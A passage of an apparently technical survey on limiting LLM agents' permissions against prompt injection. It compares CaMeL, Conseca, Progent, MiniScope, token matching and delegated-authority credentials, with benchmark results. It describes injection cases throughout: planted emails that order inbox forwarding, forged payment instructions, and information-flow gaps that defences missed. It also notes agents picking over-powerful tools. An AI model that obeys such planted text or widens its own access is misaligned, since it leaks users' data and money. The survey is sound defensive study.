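Meta illustrates the rule with an email assistant that receives spam with instructions to collect the user's private messages and forward them to the attacker. The attack works only if the assistant has all three properties, so removing any one prevents it. The assistant could read mail only from trusted senders, or work in a test environment with no private data. It could also be limited to sending mail to trusted recipients, or to sending drafts that a person has checked. If a task needs all three properties, Meta requires human approval or another reliable check.

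The report assistant has all three, since it reads company records, may retrieve a document that an outsider has altered, and sends mail. Allowing it to send mail only to Alice would satisfy the rule without limiting what it can read.

An agent's permissions can sometimes change during a session without breaking the rule. For example, an agent could search the web, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal files. Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't protect against the agent's own mistakes, and that a user may approve a warning without reading it. The rule is easy to apply because it ignores detail, but for the same reason it applies to an agent that reads one untrusted web page and one confidential file even if the two never affect each other.

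### Following the data with CaMeL

Information-flow control makes finer distinctions by labelling individual pieces of data. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) uses two labels in its basic examples, U for untrusted and S for secret. A value computed from other values inherits all their labels, so a summary that combines a web page labelled U with a payroll record labelled S is labelled both U and S. A payment tool might then reject any account number labelled U, and a mail tool might refuse to send text labelled S to someone without permission to read it. An agent can therefore read private files and also send messages, while the system prevents private data from reaching the wrong people.

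CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, applies this idea to AI agents. Suppose a user asks an assistant to find a colleague's address in the last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. The process, adapted from an example by Willison, is as follows.

1. A planning model sees the user's request but not the email. It writes a short program to fetch the email, find the address and send the reminder.
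2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the email. It keeps track of where the text came from and who may read it.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns an address. Because the address came from an untrusted email, the interpreter treats it as untrusted too.
4. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter checks the policy for the mail tool. If the user's policy already lists the address as trusted, the reminder goes out. Otherwise the system can ask the user.

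Writing the plan first prevents an email from changing which actions the agent takes. An email that says "forward the whole inbox to me" can't add a forwarding step, because the planning model never reads it. But the email could still cause the second model to return the attacker's address instead of the colleague's. Willison's earlier design, which separated the two models but didn't track data, had this weakness. CaMeL's policy check is meant to catch the substitution.

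If the report assistant used CaMeL, the line about copying in Bob would reach only the second model, and the program would still have one mail step, addressed to Alice. The assistant could adapt a little as it worked. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains that untrusted data may determine which branch of the program runs but can't add one. For example, the assistant could follow references from one record to another if the planning model had included that step.

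### How CaMeL performed

Most tests of CaMeL use AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, Slack, banking and travel settings, and 35 goals that attackers pursue by planting text where the agent will read it. Tallam and Miller cite early results in which CaMeL completed 67% of the tasks. According to Garby and colleagues, Google DeepMind's evaluation also recorded two successful attacks. In one, the user had told the agent to make a payment by following instructions in a document, which the attacker had changed. In the other, the agent only quoted a hotel review, but the benchmark's text matching counted this as a successful attack.

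Later researchers ran CaMeL under different conditions. Garby and colleagues tested it on the banking tasks with two models, GPT-5.2 and MiMo-v2.5, with the policy checks on and off. *SecureClaw* (2026), which proposes a competing defence, includes a run of CaMeL's released code, adapted for the full benchmark.

| Test | Ordinary tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Garby and colleagues, banking tasks, policies off | 67% and 71% for the two models | 5 of 622 completed runs |
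| Garby and colleagues, banking tasks, policies on | 37.5% for both models | 0 of 588 completed runs |
| *SecureClaw*, all tasks | 29 of 97 (30%) | 0 of 629 |

The completion rates come from different models, tasks and software versions, so the difference between 67% and 30% doesn't mean that CaMeL got worse. The comparison within the banking tasks is more informative. Turning on the policies stopped the few remaining attacks but nearly halved the number of completed tasks. With the policies on, each of the two models completed 18 of 48 runs, which suggests that the policies, rather than the models' abilities, caused much of the loss. Garby and colleagues cite a similar result for TypeGuard, another information-flow system, which completed 15 of 21 Slack tasks without its policies and 8 with them.

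Some of the lost tasks were reasonable requests. For example, a user might ask the agent to pay a bill whose amount and account number are in a file. The policy blocks the payment because it treats the file as untrusted. Tallam and Miller attribute many of CaMeL's failures to treating all untrusted data as equally risky.

CaMeL also reduces task completion when it has no policies, because the planning model has to write code for a tool's output before seeing it. Peters-Gill and colleagues added descriptions of each tool's output to help with this, and tested the system on AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of professional tasks for groups of agents. Completion still fell by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Better models will probably reduce this loss further, but they still can't complete a payment that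 the policy forbids.

The security benefit may also be smaller for newer models, at least against the benchmark's attacks. In an extended version of AgentDojo, CaMeL reduced the average success rate of attacks from 12.9% to 0.2%. But most of the 12.9% came from two older models, GPT-4.1 (36.1%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (24.6%). Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 1.5% of the time against Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that GPT-5.5 is immune, because attackers who adapt their methods have beaten every frontier model in large-scale tests. They also show that CaMeL's guarantee doesn't automatically extend to several agents working together.

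### Gaps in the tracking

CaMeL's guarantee depends on the interpreter tracking every flow of data, but Garby and colleagues found flows it missed. In a simplified example, a program sets a variable to "rich" and changes it to "not rich" only if a secret bank balance is low. If the balance is high, the program never changes the variable, so CaMeL never labels it secret. A later step can then send an email that depends on the variable and so reveals something about the balance. CaMeL also missed a flow when the program inserted untrusted text into a longer string, and it treated that string as trusted.

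Garby and colleagues built an alternative and proved mathematically that its tracking is sound. Their agent can also endorse a particular use of untrusted data when it writes its plan, before it has read anything an attacker could have changed, so it can pay a bill from a file if the user asked for that. With its policies always on, it completed 75% of the banking runs using GPT-5.2, and attacks succeeded in only 2 of 1,296 runs across three models. In both, the user had asked the agent to follow payment instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced them with forged ones, which labels can't distinguish from genuine ones in the same file.

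Odersky and colleagues did more of the checking before the agent acts. The agent writes its actions as code, and a compiler rejects code that could send classified data somewhere it shouldn't go. For example, the agent can summarise confidential contracts and write the result to an approved file, but the compiler won't accept a summarising function that could also contact the internet. They found no significant loss in task performance. Together with the results for endorsement, this suggests that CaMeL's heavy losses aren't inevitable, although someone still has to decide which data is confidential and where it may go.

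Some harmful combinations involve the order or number of actions rather than the movement of data. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a proposed extension of CaMeL, calls the original policies "temporally local", meaning they are poorly suited to rules about a whole sequence of steps. *Bounded Agents* (2026) keeps a session history so that it can reject prohibited combinations of actions. In its tests, each of AgentDojo's four settings needed its own list of prohibited combinations and its own way of classifying actions. An administrator must therefore anticipate the dangerous combinations, which is also what makes reviewing permissions difficult.

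### The cost in blocked work

The stricter fixed limits would rule out many jobs people want agents to do. One proposal that David C discusses would reduce a model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. An agent reading a stranger's email could then do only what the organisation would let the stranger do, so it couldn't, for instance, record a new supplier's invoice in the accounts. The proposal's author accepted that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents", according to The Record, a cybersecurity news outlet.

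Some researchers consider this kind of loss worthwhile. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Willison, 2025) discusses a paper by researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere, which recommends designs that deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks. Such designs suit a job like OCBC's memos, where the steps are known and a mistake could be serious, but they are a poor fit for a general office assistant, which is valued mainly for handling requests nobody planned for.

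Maintaining the limits takes work too. In CaMeL, each tool has its own policy, and Tallam and Miller warn that a company with hundreds of tools could end up with duplicated and inconsistent rules. Asking the user whenever a policy blocks an action would let the agent finish some tasks it otherwise couldn't, but only if the requests are few enough for users to read.

For the report assistant, the drawback would come from fixing the list of records rather than the recipient. If an approved record refers to a contract that isn't on the list, the assistant has to leave the contract out or stop and ask, even if the user would have agreed immediately. An administrator could avoid the interruption by approving the whole contracts folder in advance, but then the assistant could read every contract in it to write one report.

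## The case for permissions that change with the task

If the report assistant could gain access to a single contract when a record refers to it, nobody would have to choose between accepting an incomplete report and opening the whole contracts folder to the assistant. Supporters of permissions that change with the task argue that agents need such permissions because they choose their own route to a goal. Nobody knows the route in advance, so fixed permissions have to cover every plausible one, which is more access than any single route requires.

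The report assistant might find its figures in contracts, supplier letters or the accounts, and might analyse them on the company's machines or through a hosted service. A scope that covers all these options lets the assistant read all three sets of records and send them outside the company, even if this month's report needs only the accounts and a local spreadsheet.

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives a similar example from coding. With one common type of GitHub token, an agent can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can change things, in every repository its user can reach. It needs only two read-only tools to summarise the open issues in one repository. An attacker could exploit the extra access to make the agent publish the user's private repositories, by planting an instruction in a public one. A token that can only read a single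 repository would prevent this, but it wouldn't be enough if the user next asked the agent to fix a failing build, which requires writing code.

Noyan points out in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* that an agent can't misuse a credential it doesn't have. Working out which permissions an agent doesn't need is difficult, and researchers have tried several methods.

### Conseca: a policy for each task

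Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025) argue in *Contextual Agent Security* that the same action can be right in one context and wrong in another. For example, an agent may reasonably delete emails when its user wants to clear out junk, but not when she wants a summary. Conseca, a prototype from Google, writes a new security policy for every request.

1. The user makes a request. Conseca adds trusted context, meaning information that the developer considers safe from attackers. In the prototype this includes the date, the users' email addresses, and the names of files and folders.
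2. A language model reads the request, the trusted context and the tools' documentation, and writes the policy. For each command, the policy states whether the agent may use it, with which arguments, and why.
3. Ordinary software checks every command the agent proposes. If the policy forbids a command, the agent receives the reason and can try something else.

In one example, Alice asks her agent to answer urgent work emails. The policy lets the agent send mail only from her account, only to addresses at her company and only with "urgent" in the subject line, and it forbids deleting anything. The model that writes the policy never sees the emails, so an instruction hidden in one can't change the policy.

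Tsai and Bagdasarian tested Conseca on 20 office tasks, such as backing up important files by email, on a computer with invented files and mailboxes for ten users. They ran an agent based on Gemini 1.5 Pro under four policies and averaged the results over five trials.

| Policy | Tasks completed, out of 20 | Blocked inappropriate actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 | No |
| Fixed: everything except deletion | 12.2 | No |
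| Fixed: no changes to anything | 0 | Yes |
| Conseca | 12.0 | Yes |

One test for inappropriate actions used a planted email that told the agent to forward all messages about urgent security vulnerabilities to an employee. With no policy, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort her mail. Conseca blocked the forwarding in all but one task, where the user had asked the agent to carry out the tasks in her urgent emails.

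Conseca therefore completed about as many tasks as the loose fixed policy while blocking an action that the loose policy allowed. But the strict fixed policy was a weak baseline. It forbade all changes, and every task required changing something, so it could not complete any. A competent administrator would have written a policy between the strict and loose ones. The security test was also very small, since it used a single planted email.

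Conseca writes the policy before the agent starts, so permissions can change between tasks but not during them. Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge that Conseca can't predict which actions to allow when the user says "carry out the tasks requested in my manager's email". The same problem would arise if the report assistant discovered a contract halfway through its task.

### Progent: rules that change during the task

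*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) lets an agent's permission policy change while the agent works. The policy is a list of rules, each naming a tool and setting conditions on its arguments, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and may propose a revision after a tool returns a result. In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to do whatever a particular to-do email says.

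1. The first policy allows only a search for that email.
2. The email turns out to ask for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's Slack account. The model proposes adding tools for reading mail, looking up the account and posting to Slack. This revision widens the policy, so it needs approval.
3. The agent looks up the account, and the model proposes limiting posts to it. This revision narrows the policy, so Progent applies it automatically.
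4. One of the recent messages contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. If the instruction fools the model into proposing a tool for sending email, the policy would widen again, and the approver can refuse.

A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, decides which revisions need approval, rather than the language model. It compares the old policy P with the revised policy P′. The revision is a narrowing if the old policy already allowed every tool call that the new one allows, or A(P′) ⊆ A(P), where A(P) is the set of tool calls that P allows. Any other revision counts as an expansion, even if it removes ten permissions and adds one.

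Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o on two prompt injection benchmarks, AgentDojo and ASB. On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, the figures were 70.3% and 3.9%. Agents completed about as many tasks as before on both benchmarks. In both tests, Progent automatically approved every expansion of the agent's permissions, to simulate a careless user.

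| Setting | Successful attacks on AgentDojo |
|---|---|
| No defence | 39.9% |
| First policy stays fixed | 2.5% |
| Progent accepts every revision | 1.0% |
| A person reviews the first policy and every expansion | 0% |

Most of the improvement came from writing a policy for the specific task, and keeping that policy fixed was nearly as safe as updating it. But updating it stopped more attacks and let agents complete more tasks, even though Progent accepted every expansion. This is probably because revisions also tighten the rules. After the third step in the example, the agent can post to only one Slack account, a restriction nobody could have specified at the start. Refusing every expansion stopped slightly more attacks than accepting them all.

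The 0% result depends on Shi and colleagues' assumption that a reviewer with strong security awareness would reject any malicious address. It therefore shows what careful review can achieve, and actual users may be less careful. Only 6% of revisions were expansions, so a reviewer would have had little to do. An agent exploring a large archive would probably need expansions more often, since AgentDojo's requests usually state a clear goal.

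### MiniScope: the smallest scopes for a plan

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) takes a plan submitted by the agent and calculates the smallest set of existing OAuth scopes that covers it, without using a language model to choose permissions.

The calculation is harder than it sounds because scopes overlap. In Google Calendar, for instance, 24 of the 37 operations are available through more than one scope. MiniScope gives each scope a cost, which is the number of operations it allows, and solves this problem:

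minimise Σ cost(s) · x(s), where x(s) is 1 if MiniScope selects scope s and 0 if it doesn't,

such that at least one selected scope covers each operation in the plan.

Suppose a plan needs two operations. The narrowest scope for each allows two operations, for a total of four, but a third scope covers both needs and allows only three. Picking the narrowest scope for each operation separately would miss that third scope. If the user has already granted some scopes, MiniScope keeps those and finds the additional scopes that allow the fewest operations in total.

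MiniScope then asks the user to refuse the new scopes or allow them once, for the session, or always. It holds the user's credentials itself and checks every call. If an email contains an instruction to delete it after replying, and the agent adds the deletion to its plan, the user sees a request for permission to delete mail.

Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on invented requests for ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom. Given the same plans and lists of scopes, commercial language models found the smallest set of scopes 70–83% of the time and open models 20–34%, with more mistakes when a plan involved several applications. MiniScope added only 1–6% to task time. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, it asked for confirmation on 18–60% of requests, depending on the type of user.

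They also found six connectors in ChatGPT and Claude that requested more access than their functions needed. For example, ChatGPT's Gmail connector offered only reading functions, which needed scopes covering 32 operations, but it requested scopes covering 50, including modifying and deleting emails.

The smallest set of permissions isn't always the safest. This cost measure counts operations, so it rates a scope with two harmless reading operations as worse than one with a single destructive operation, although developers can substitute a different measure. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) also notes that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether there is only one best set. If two sets tie, but one allows more reading and the other more writing, counting operations can't determine which is better.

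### Matching tokens to the meaning of a task

MiniScope sits between the agent and the services it uses. *Delegated Authorization for Agents Constrained to Semantic Task-to-Scope Matching* (El Helou, Troiani and colleagues, 2025) instead changes the authorisation server, which issues the tokens. An ordinary authorisation server receives the scopes an agent requests but not the user's original request. In this design, a trusted proxy passes the user's original words to the server, where a language model checks whether each requested tool suits the task. The server then issues a token with only the matching scopes. An agent asked to list a company's search services, for example, couldn't add a scope for listing its cloud subscriptions.

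To test the matching, El Helou and colleagues built a dataset called ASTRA from the tools on 12 real MCP servers. GPT-4o, which also did the matching, wrote tasks that needed one, two or three tools without naming them. The researchers then paired each task with tools it needed and tools it didn't. Most of the wrong tools came from the same server as the right ones, which made them plausible.

| Tools needed | Correct decisions | Needed tools approved |
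|---|---|---|
| One | 96% | 99% |
| Two | 86% | 82% |
| Three | 72% | 57% |

Refusing one necessary tool can stop a task, and the matcher wrongly refused access in up to 78% of the three-tool tasks. In addition, about a fifth of the requests it approved for three-tool tasks were for tools the task didn't need.

The matcher did better on a public dataset, Toucan, where it approved 86% of the necessary tools in three-tool tasks. El Helou and colleagues attribute the difference to Toucan's requests, which often list the required actions one by one. People rarely give an assistant such explicit instructions. A request like "Prepare a report from the approved records" doesn't specify which tools the work will take. A newer model would probably make fewer mistakes, but it would still have to guess which tools are needed.

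### Choosing a plan that needs less

MiniScope can minimise the permissions for a plan, but the plan itself may be needlessly intrusive. Zhou and Zhang therefore argue that least privilege should begin when the agent chooses its plan. They express this as a condition:

choose π ∈ Π_q(g) such that A(π) ⊆ G

Here g is the goal and Π_q(g) is the set of plans that achieve it to at least quality q. A(π) is the set of permissions that plan π requires, and G is the set the current grant provides. The agent should choose a plan that is good enough and needs no new permissions.

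Suppose the report assistant's grant lets it read the approved records, process them on the company's machines, share the draft with the reviewing agent and send the approved summary to Alice. It considers two plans.

| Permission | In the grant | Local plan | Hosted plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the approved records | Yes | Needed | Needed |
| Process them locally | Yes | Needed | Not needed |
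| Read a larger set of records | No | Not needed | Needed |
| Disclose records to the analysis service | No | Not needed | Needed |
| Share the draft with the reviewer | Yes | Needed | Needed |
| Send the approved summary to Alice | Yes | Needed | Needed |

The local plan meets the condition, but the hosted plan doesn't because it needs two permissions outside the grant. If both would produce a good enough report, the assistant should process the records locally. If MiniScope received only the hosted plan, it would correctly calculate that the plan requires disclosure and ask the user to approve it. She might agree without learning that the report didn't require disclosure.

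If local processing isn't accurate enough, the local plan is no longer in Π_q(g) and nothing meets the condition. Zhou and Zhang suggest that the system could then propose a specific addition to the grant, offer a less ambitious report or ask the user to clarify what she wants.

The condition can't help when the grant is already too wide. If an administrator had permitted disclosure to the analysis service and access to the larger set of records, both plans would qualify. Zhou and Zhang would then compare the plans on access, disclosure, cost and user effort. They accept that some plans can't be clearly ranked, for example when one needs sensitive local files and the other sends less sensitive data outside.

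Agents don't yet reliably pick the less intrusive option. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 models chose a more powerful tool than necessary more than 30% of the time. They propose giving the agent a limited budget and showing it a price for each permission. The price might give reading a weight of 1, writing 3 and administration 9. It also rises as the agent approaches a forbidden combination. Under Meta's Rule of Two, an agent with one of the three risky properties would pay 1.5 times the base price, and an agent with two would pay 3 times. The system would refuse the third property at any price. Extra permissions expire, and the agent can give them up early to save its budget. Parkinson and colleagues haven't tested whether agents would respond to these prices.

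Training may help too. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) describes a model trained to give narrower permissions to the agents it delegates work to. In the paper's case study, the model had to check a disputed boundary using satellite images, survey data and legal documents. It gave each of three specialist agents only the tools and files needed for its part, and they still completed the task.

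### Exploring before asking for more

An agent often has to explore before it can tell which plans are adequate, but exploring usually requires less access than carrying out a plan. Zhou and Zhang propose staged authorisation, in which the user first approves limited exploration. The agent uses what it learns to look for an adequate plan within the permissions it already has, and requests any further access separately. For the report assistant, the stages might be as follows:

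1. The user lets the assistant read the approved records and search the titles in the contracts folder, but not open the contracts.
2. The assistant finds a record that refers to a particular contract, and checks whether it can write an adequate report without it.
3. If it can't, it asks for that one contract and explains why.
4. The user approves the request, and the rest of the folder stays closed.

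The Model Context Protocol similarly recommends starting with minimal scopes and requesting more when needed, according to *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*. Progent's first policy in the to-do example, which allowed only a search for one email, also works as an exploration stage.

Exploration has its own risks. A contract's title can reveal a confidential acquisition, and withdrawing a permission doesn't erase what the agent has already read. Parkinson and colleagues would therefore keep a record of the risky properties an agent has had in a session, even after the permissions expire. If the assistant had read an untrusted web page and a confidential contract, giving up access to the contract wouldn't allow it to gain an outside channel later in the session.

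### When a model writes the permissions

A fixed list of permissions can be wrong, but nothing the agent reads can add to it. If a language model writes or expands the list, its own mistakes or an attacker's text can lead it to grant permissions it shouldn't. A harmful action under those permissions would be authorised, so someone checking the log later might find nothing unusual.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that malicious text in a tool's result may lead Progent's update step to relax the rules. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) raises a related concern about a system by Sharma and colleagues that derives permissions from the wording of the user's task. The wording can be ambiguous, and a manipulated prompt may lead to broader permissions than the user intended. The matcher's wrong approvals on ASTRA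 show that a model can also grant too much without an attack.

Shi and colleagues tested this concern by planting instructions for the model to permit whatever tools the attack needed, and having Progent approve every expansion of permissions. Attacks succeeded only marginally more often than before. The result is encouraging, but it covers only three kinds of attack on one benchmark and depends on the model usually recognising a bad instruction.

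### Choosing within a grant and expanding it

Zhou and Zhang offer a better reply, one that doesn't depend on the model's judgement. They distinguish between making a choice that a grant already permits and expanding the grant. The report assistant's grant allows it to look up Alice's address in the company directory, but copying in Bob would require a wider grant. The assistant can use the directory to identify people, but it can use a retrieved document only as a source of facts for the report. Only the user or an approver she has designated can add a recipient.

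The user can also give a source more authority in advance. For example, she could let the agent follow instructions in her manager's task list, but only within a limited set of actions. This would partly solve Conseca's problem with the manager's email, because the agent could follow new instructions without gaining permissions that the user hadn't considered.

Software can enforce the distinction. Progent compares policies and sends expansions for approval. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes CapScope, a system for coding agents that sets a ceiling on permissions for the whole task before the model sees any text from the code repository or any tool output. When the agent delegates part of the work, the second agent can receive only permissions under that ceiling. An attacker who plants text in the repository can influence how the agents use their permissions but can't raise the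 ceiling.

Permissions that change with the task protect well against injected text, provided that the model can't approve expansions of its own permissions. They protect less well against mistakes in the original grant. If the model turns "send the summary to Alice" into a general permission to send mail, it can also send the summary to Bob without approval.

Narrowing a policy can also be dangerous in the same situation. Suppose Progent's first policy allows mail to anyone, and a forged document gives an attacker's address as Alice's. Progent would automatically apply a revision that limits mail to that address, because the revision allows fewer calls than before. The assistant would then send the summary to the attacker. To prevent this, the first policy would have to limit mail to the directory's address for Alice before the assistant reads any documents.

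An agent can misuse even correctly granted permissions without exceeding them. In a pilot for *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026), an agent made a legitimate payment twice. Its scope allowed the payment but did not limit how many times the agent could make it. MiniScope does not protect against other calls within a scope the user has granted. Shi and colleagues left out two AgentDojo attacks that steer the agent towards a different but genuine hotel.

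Many agents also lack the checks that the reply depends on. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited common agent frameworks and found that, by default, they control which tools an agent can use but don't authorise the values in each call. Developers have to add the check that tells Alice's address from Bob's.

The case for permissions that change with the task is therefore strongest when they change within a fixed limit. For the report assistant, the recipient can stay fixed while the list of records grows, since the user knows from the start who should receive the summary but not which contracts it will draw on. If she later decides that Bob should have a copy, the system must confirm that the approval came from her and not from a document the assistant has read.

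## The case for authenticating agents and the authority delegated to them

If the report assistant's user approves sending Bob a copy, the mail service needs a way to check that she really did. It can't rely on the assistant to confirm this, because a line in a document could have led the assistant to claim an approval she never gave. Supporters of authenticated delegation therefore want a service to verify for itself that it is dealing with an AI agent, whom the agent acts for, and what that person has permitted it to do.

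*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) argues for authenticating agents and the authority delegated to them, and proposes doing so with existing web standards. In one example, a doctor logs a text-only diagnostic agent into a patient portal with ordinary credentials. The portal treats the agent as a doctor and gives it the whole record, including a specialist's video assessment that the agent can't process. The doctor overlooks the agent's routine note that it didn't use all the available information. If the portal had identified the agent as text-only, it could have prompted a person to review the video.

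When agents deal with each other, each needs assurance about whom the other represents. If an insurer's agent cannot verify that a claim comes from a hospital's agent, an impostor could submit a false claim in the hospital's name, and an insurer worried about impostors might reject a genuine one.

### Three linked credentials

South and colleagues build on OpenID Connect, an extension of OAuth that lets a service confirm who a user is. The user signs in to an OpenID provider, such as Google or her employer, and the provider issues a signed token with information about her. The proposed design uses three tokens:

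- The user's ID token is the one that OpenID Connect already uses.
- The agent-ID token identifies the agent. It can also describe the agent's abilities, limitations and links to other systems.
- The delegation token authorises this agent to act for this user. It states the limits and when the authority ends, and the user signs it.

The delegation token refers to the other two, for example through a hash, a short fingerprint that software computes from a file's contents. If U is the user's token, A is the agent's token and h is the hash function, the delegation token is roughly:

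D = (h(U), h(A), limits, expiry), signed by the user

Changing anything in U or A would change its fingerprint, so nobody can take a permission meant for one agent and attach it to another. A service that receives the three tokens checks them in turn:

1. It verifies the user's and agent's tokens with the OpenID provider.
2. It computes their fingerprints and compares them with the two in the delegation token.
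3. It checks the user's signature, the expiry time and whether she has withdrawn the permission.
4. It compares the agent's request with the limits.

The user must first register the agent with the provider, though a vendor could do this in the background when she creates an assistant. The design may also require a separate sign-in for each service, which South and colleagues compare to setting up a new email program. An agent could skip these sign-ins by presenting the delegation token directly, but the service would then lose some assurance that the token is current.

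### Turning plain language into limits

The fourth check works only if software can interpret the limits. South and colleagues distinguish resource limits, such as which folders an agent may open, from task limits, such as "draft a financial report". Ordinary software can reliably enforce a read-only folder, but it can't easily enforce a task limit because an open-ended task doesn't correspond to a fixed list of operations. South and colleagues therefore rely on resource limits for security and treat task instructions as guidance for the agent.

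Few users would write such limits in a formal policy language, so a language model drafts the rules for them. In the paper's example, a user writes that the agent may read and change the directories for "projectAlpha" but may not open any financial folders. The model lists the matching directories and writes a rule for each, including one that denies access to a folder called "financials2023". The user reviews the rules and corrects them if necessary, and ordinary software then enforces them.

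Google's Conseca, described earlier, also has a model write the policy, but in South and colleagues' proposal the user confirms it before the agent starts. This review would help most with short policies. If the model turned "send the summary to Alice" into permission to send mail to anyone, the user could spot the mistake among four rules but might miss it among sixty. South and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers can overlook subtle errors and that an attacker might manipulate the model that writes the rules. They leave tests of the model's reliability to future work. In El Helou and colleagues' results, a similar matching step often made mistakes when a task needed three tools, which suggests that those tests matter.

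### A token for the report assistant

Suppose the review is complete and the assistant is ready to send the summary. In the approach Otsuka and colleagues describe, the assistant presents its own credential and the user's token to an authorisation server. The server issues a new token for this one step, with separate fields for the user and the agent. The values below are illustrative.

| Field | Label | Value | What the mail service learns |
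|---|---|---|---|
| User | sub | The user's company account | Whose authority the assistant is using |
| Agent | act | Report assistant, instance 12 | Which program is making the request |
| Service | aud | The company's mail service | That the token is meant for this service; the records database would refuse it |
| Scope | scope | Send the approved summary to Alice's directory address | What the assistant may do |
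| Expiry | exp | Ten minutes after issue | When to stop accepting the token |

The authorisation server signs the token, so the mail service would detect any change to these fields. If the assistant replaced Alice's address with Bob's, the signature would no longer match.

An ordinary OAuth scope would specify only "send mail". *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), points to Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension that can express more detailed permissions. The extension puts these in a separate field, which the table combines with the scope. The mail service would also have to interpret and enforce them. Even then, a valid token wouldn't prove that the summary is accurate or that the user would approve of its contents.

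The agent field is harder to fill in than the user field. "Report assistant" could mean the underlying language model, the combination of instructions and tools the company set up, or a single running copy. Otsuka and colleagues treat these as separate identities because a company can run thousands of copies of the same agent at once. An investigator needs to know which copy sent a message, but an administrator deciding what to permit probably cares more about the agent's instructions and tools.

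If the assistant impersonated the user instead, it would present her own token, which has no agent field, and the mail service would record that she had sent the summary. With both identities in the token, the log shows that the assistant sent it for her, and the company can block the assistant without locking her out of her account.

Agents still commonly impersonate their users. NIST reports that people often share their passwords with agents, or run agents on their computers under their own accounts. Agents that operate a browser are especially hard to identify, because they click through the same pages as the user. According to *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, it is nearly impossible for current authorisation systems to tell the two apart.

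A token that names an agent also has to be usable only by that agent. Anyone who steals an ordinary bearer token can use it, whatever name is in the agent field. Tying the token to a private key that only the agent holds prevents this. The agent uses the key to sign details of each request, such as the time and the address it is contacting, and a thief who copies the token can't produce a valid signature without the key.

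The agent needs a trustworthy way to get its key and identity. SPIRE checks properties of a running program, such as its software image and cloud account, before issuing it a short-lived identity, so another program on the same computer can't get the agent's identity just by requesting it. Otsuka and colleagues report that the payments company Block uses this approach with OAuth in production, which is better evidence that it is practical than a proposal alone.

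### Delegating to the reviewing agent

The assistant also has to share its draft with another agent for review. If it passed on its own token, the reviewing agent could do everything the assistant can. It should pass on only the permissions needed for the review.

| Permission | Report assistant | Reviewing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Read the approved records | Yes | No |
| Read the draft | Yes | Yes, for one hour |
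| Send the approved summary to Alice | Yes | No |

The reviewing agent might in turn ask a third agent to check the arithmetic. It could let that agent read the draft, but it couldn't let it read the records. In general, if Pₙ is the set of permissions at one step and R is the set that the next agent requests, the next agent receives at most:

Pₙ₊₁ = R ∩ Pₙ

The result cannot exceed Pₙ, whatever the next agent requests. This stops the reviewing agent from gaining mail access through the assistant, but it doesn't remove permissions the reviewing agent has from elsewhere. If the reviewing agent has its own mail account, the company must restrict that account separately.

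*Identity Management for Agentic AI* describes two ways to enforce the narrowing. In the first, the assistant requests a narrower token from an authorisation server each time it delegates. The server can apply the company's current policy and refuse a request that would widen the permissions, but every delegation has to wait for the server's response.

The second uses tokens that an agent can narrow without contacting a server. In one such format, the macaroon, the issuing service starts with a secret key k and computes a signature s₀ = HMAC(k, identifier), where HMAC is a hash that depends on a key. To add a restriction such as "read the draft only", the assistant computes

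s₁ = HMAC(s₀, restriction)

and passes on the restriction and s₁, but not s₀. The reviewing agent can add another restriction in the same way. It can't remove the first one, because that would require s₀, and nobody can feasibly work backwards from s₁ to s₀. The service knows k, so it can recompute the whole sequence and check every restriction.

The second method is faster but makes permissions harder to withdraw. If the user stops the assistant, the reviewing agent may still hold a valid token that no central server has a record of. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* describes this problem as largely unsolved. It discusses new standards that would let an identity provider notify other services when a user revokes access. It also suggests limiting how many times an agent can use a token. A reviewing agent that can open the draft only twice can do little harm before the notice arrives,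 and a payment token that works once would prevent an accidental second payment.

### Signed authority for payroll and shopping

Terminal 3's payroll credential, which the human resources director issues before each monthly run, grants authority for one job. Its cap on the total transfer would stop a run that paid everyone twice, but the cap alone would not stop a small overpayment to one person.

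Unlike the director, who knows the details of a payroll run beforehand, a shopper often doesn't know exactly what she will buy. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, as *Identity Management for Agentic AI* described it in October 2025, therefore divides the authority into two signed documents, called mandates. Suppose a user asks her agent to buy two concert tickets for no more than $80 each.

1. She signs an Intent Mandate that records her instruction and the price limit.
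2. The agent finds two tickets at $75.
3. She approves that purchase, and her approval signs a Cart Mandate for those particular tickets.

She can also authorise the purchase in advance. The agent may then create the Cart Mandate itself if the purchase exactly meets the Intent Mandate's conditions. In either case, the mandates leave a record that connects the payment to her instruction. Sharma and colleagues found that scope-based checks accepted transfers with altered amounts and recipients. A Cart Mandate covers a specific purchase, so altered details wouldn't match it.

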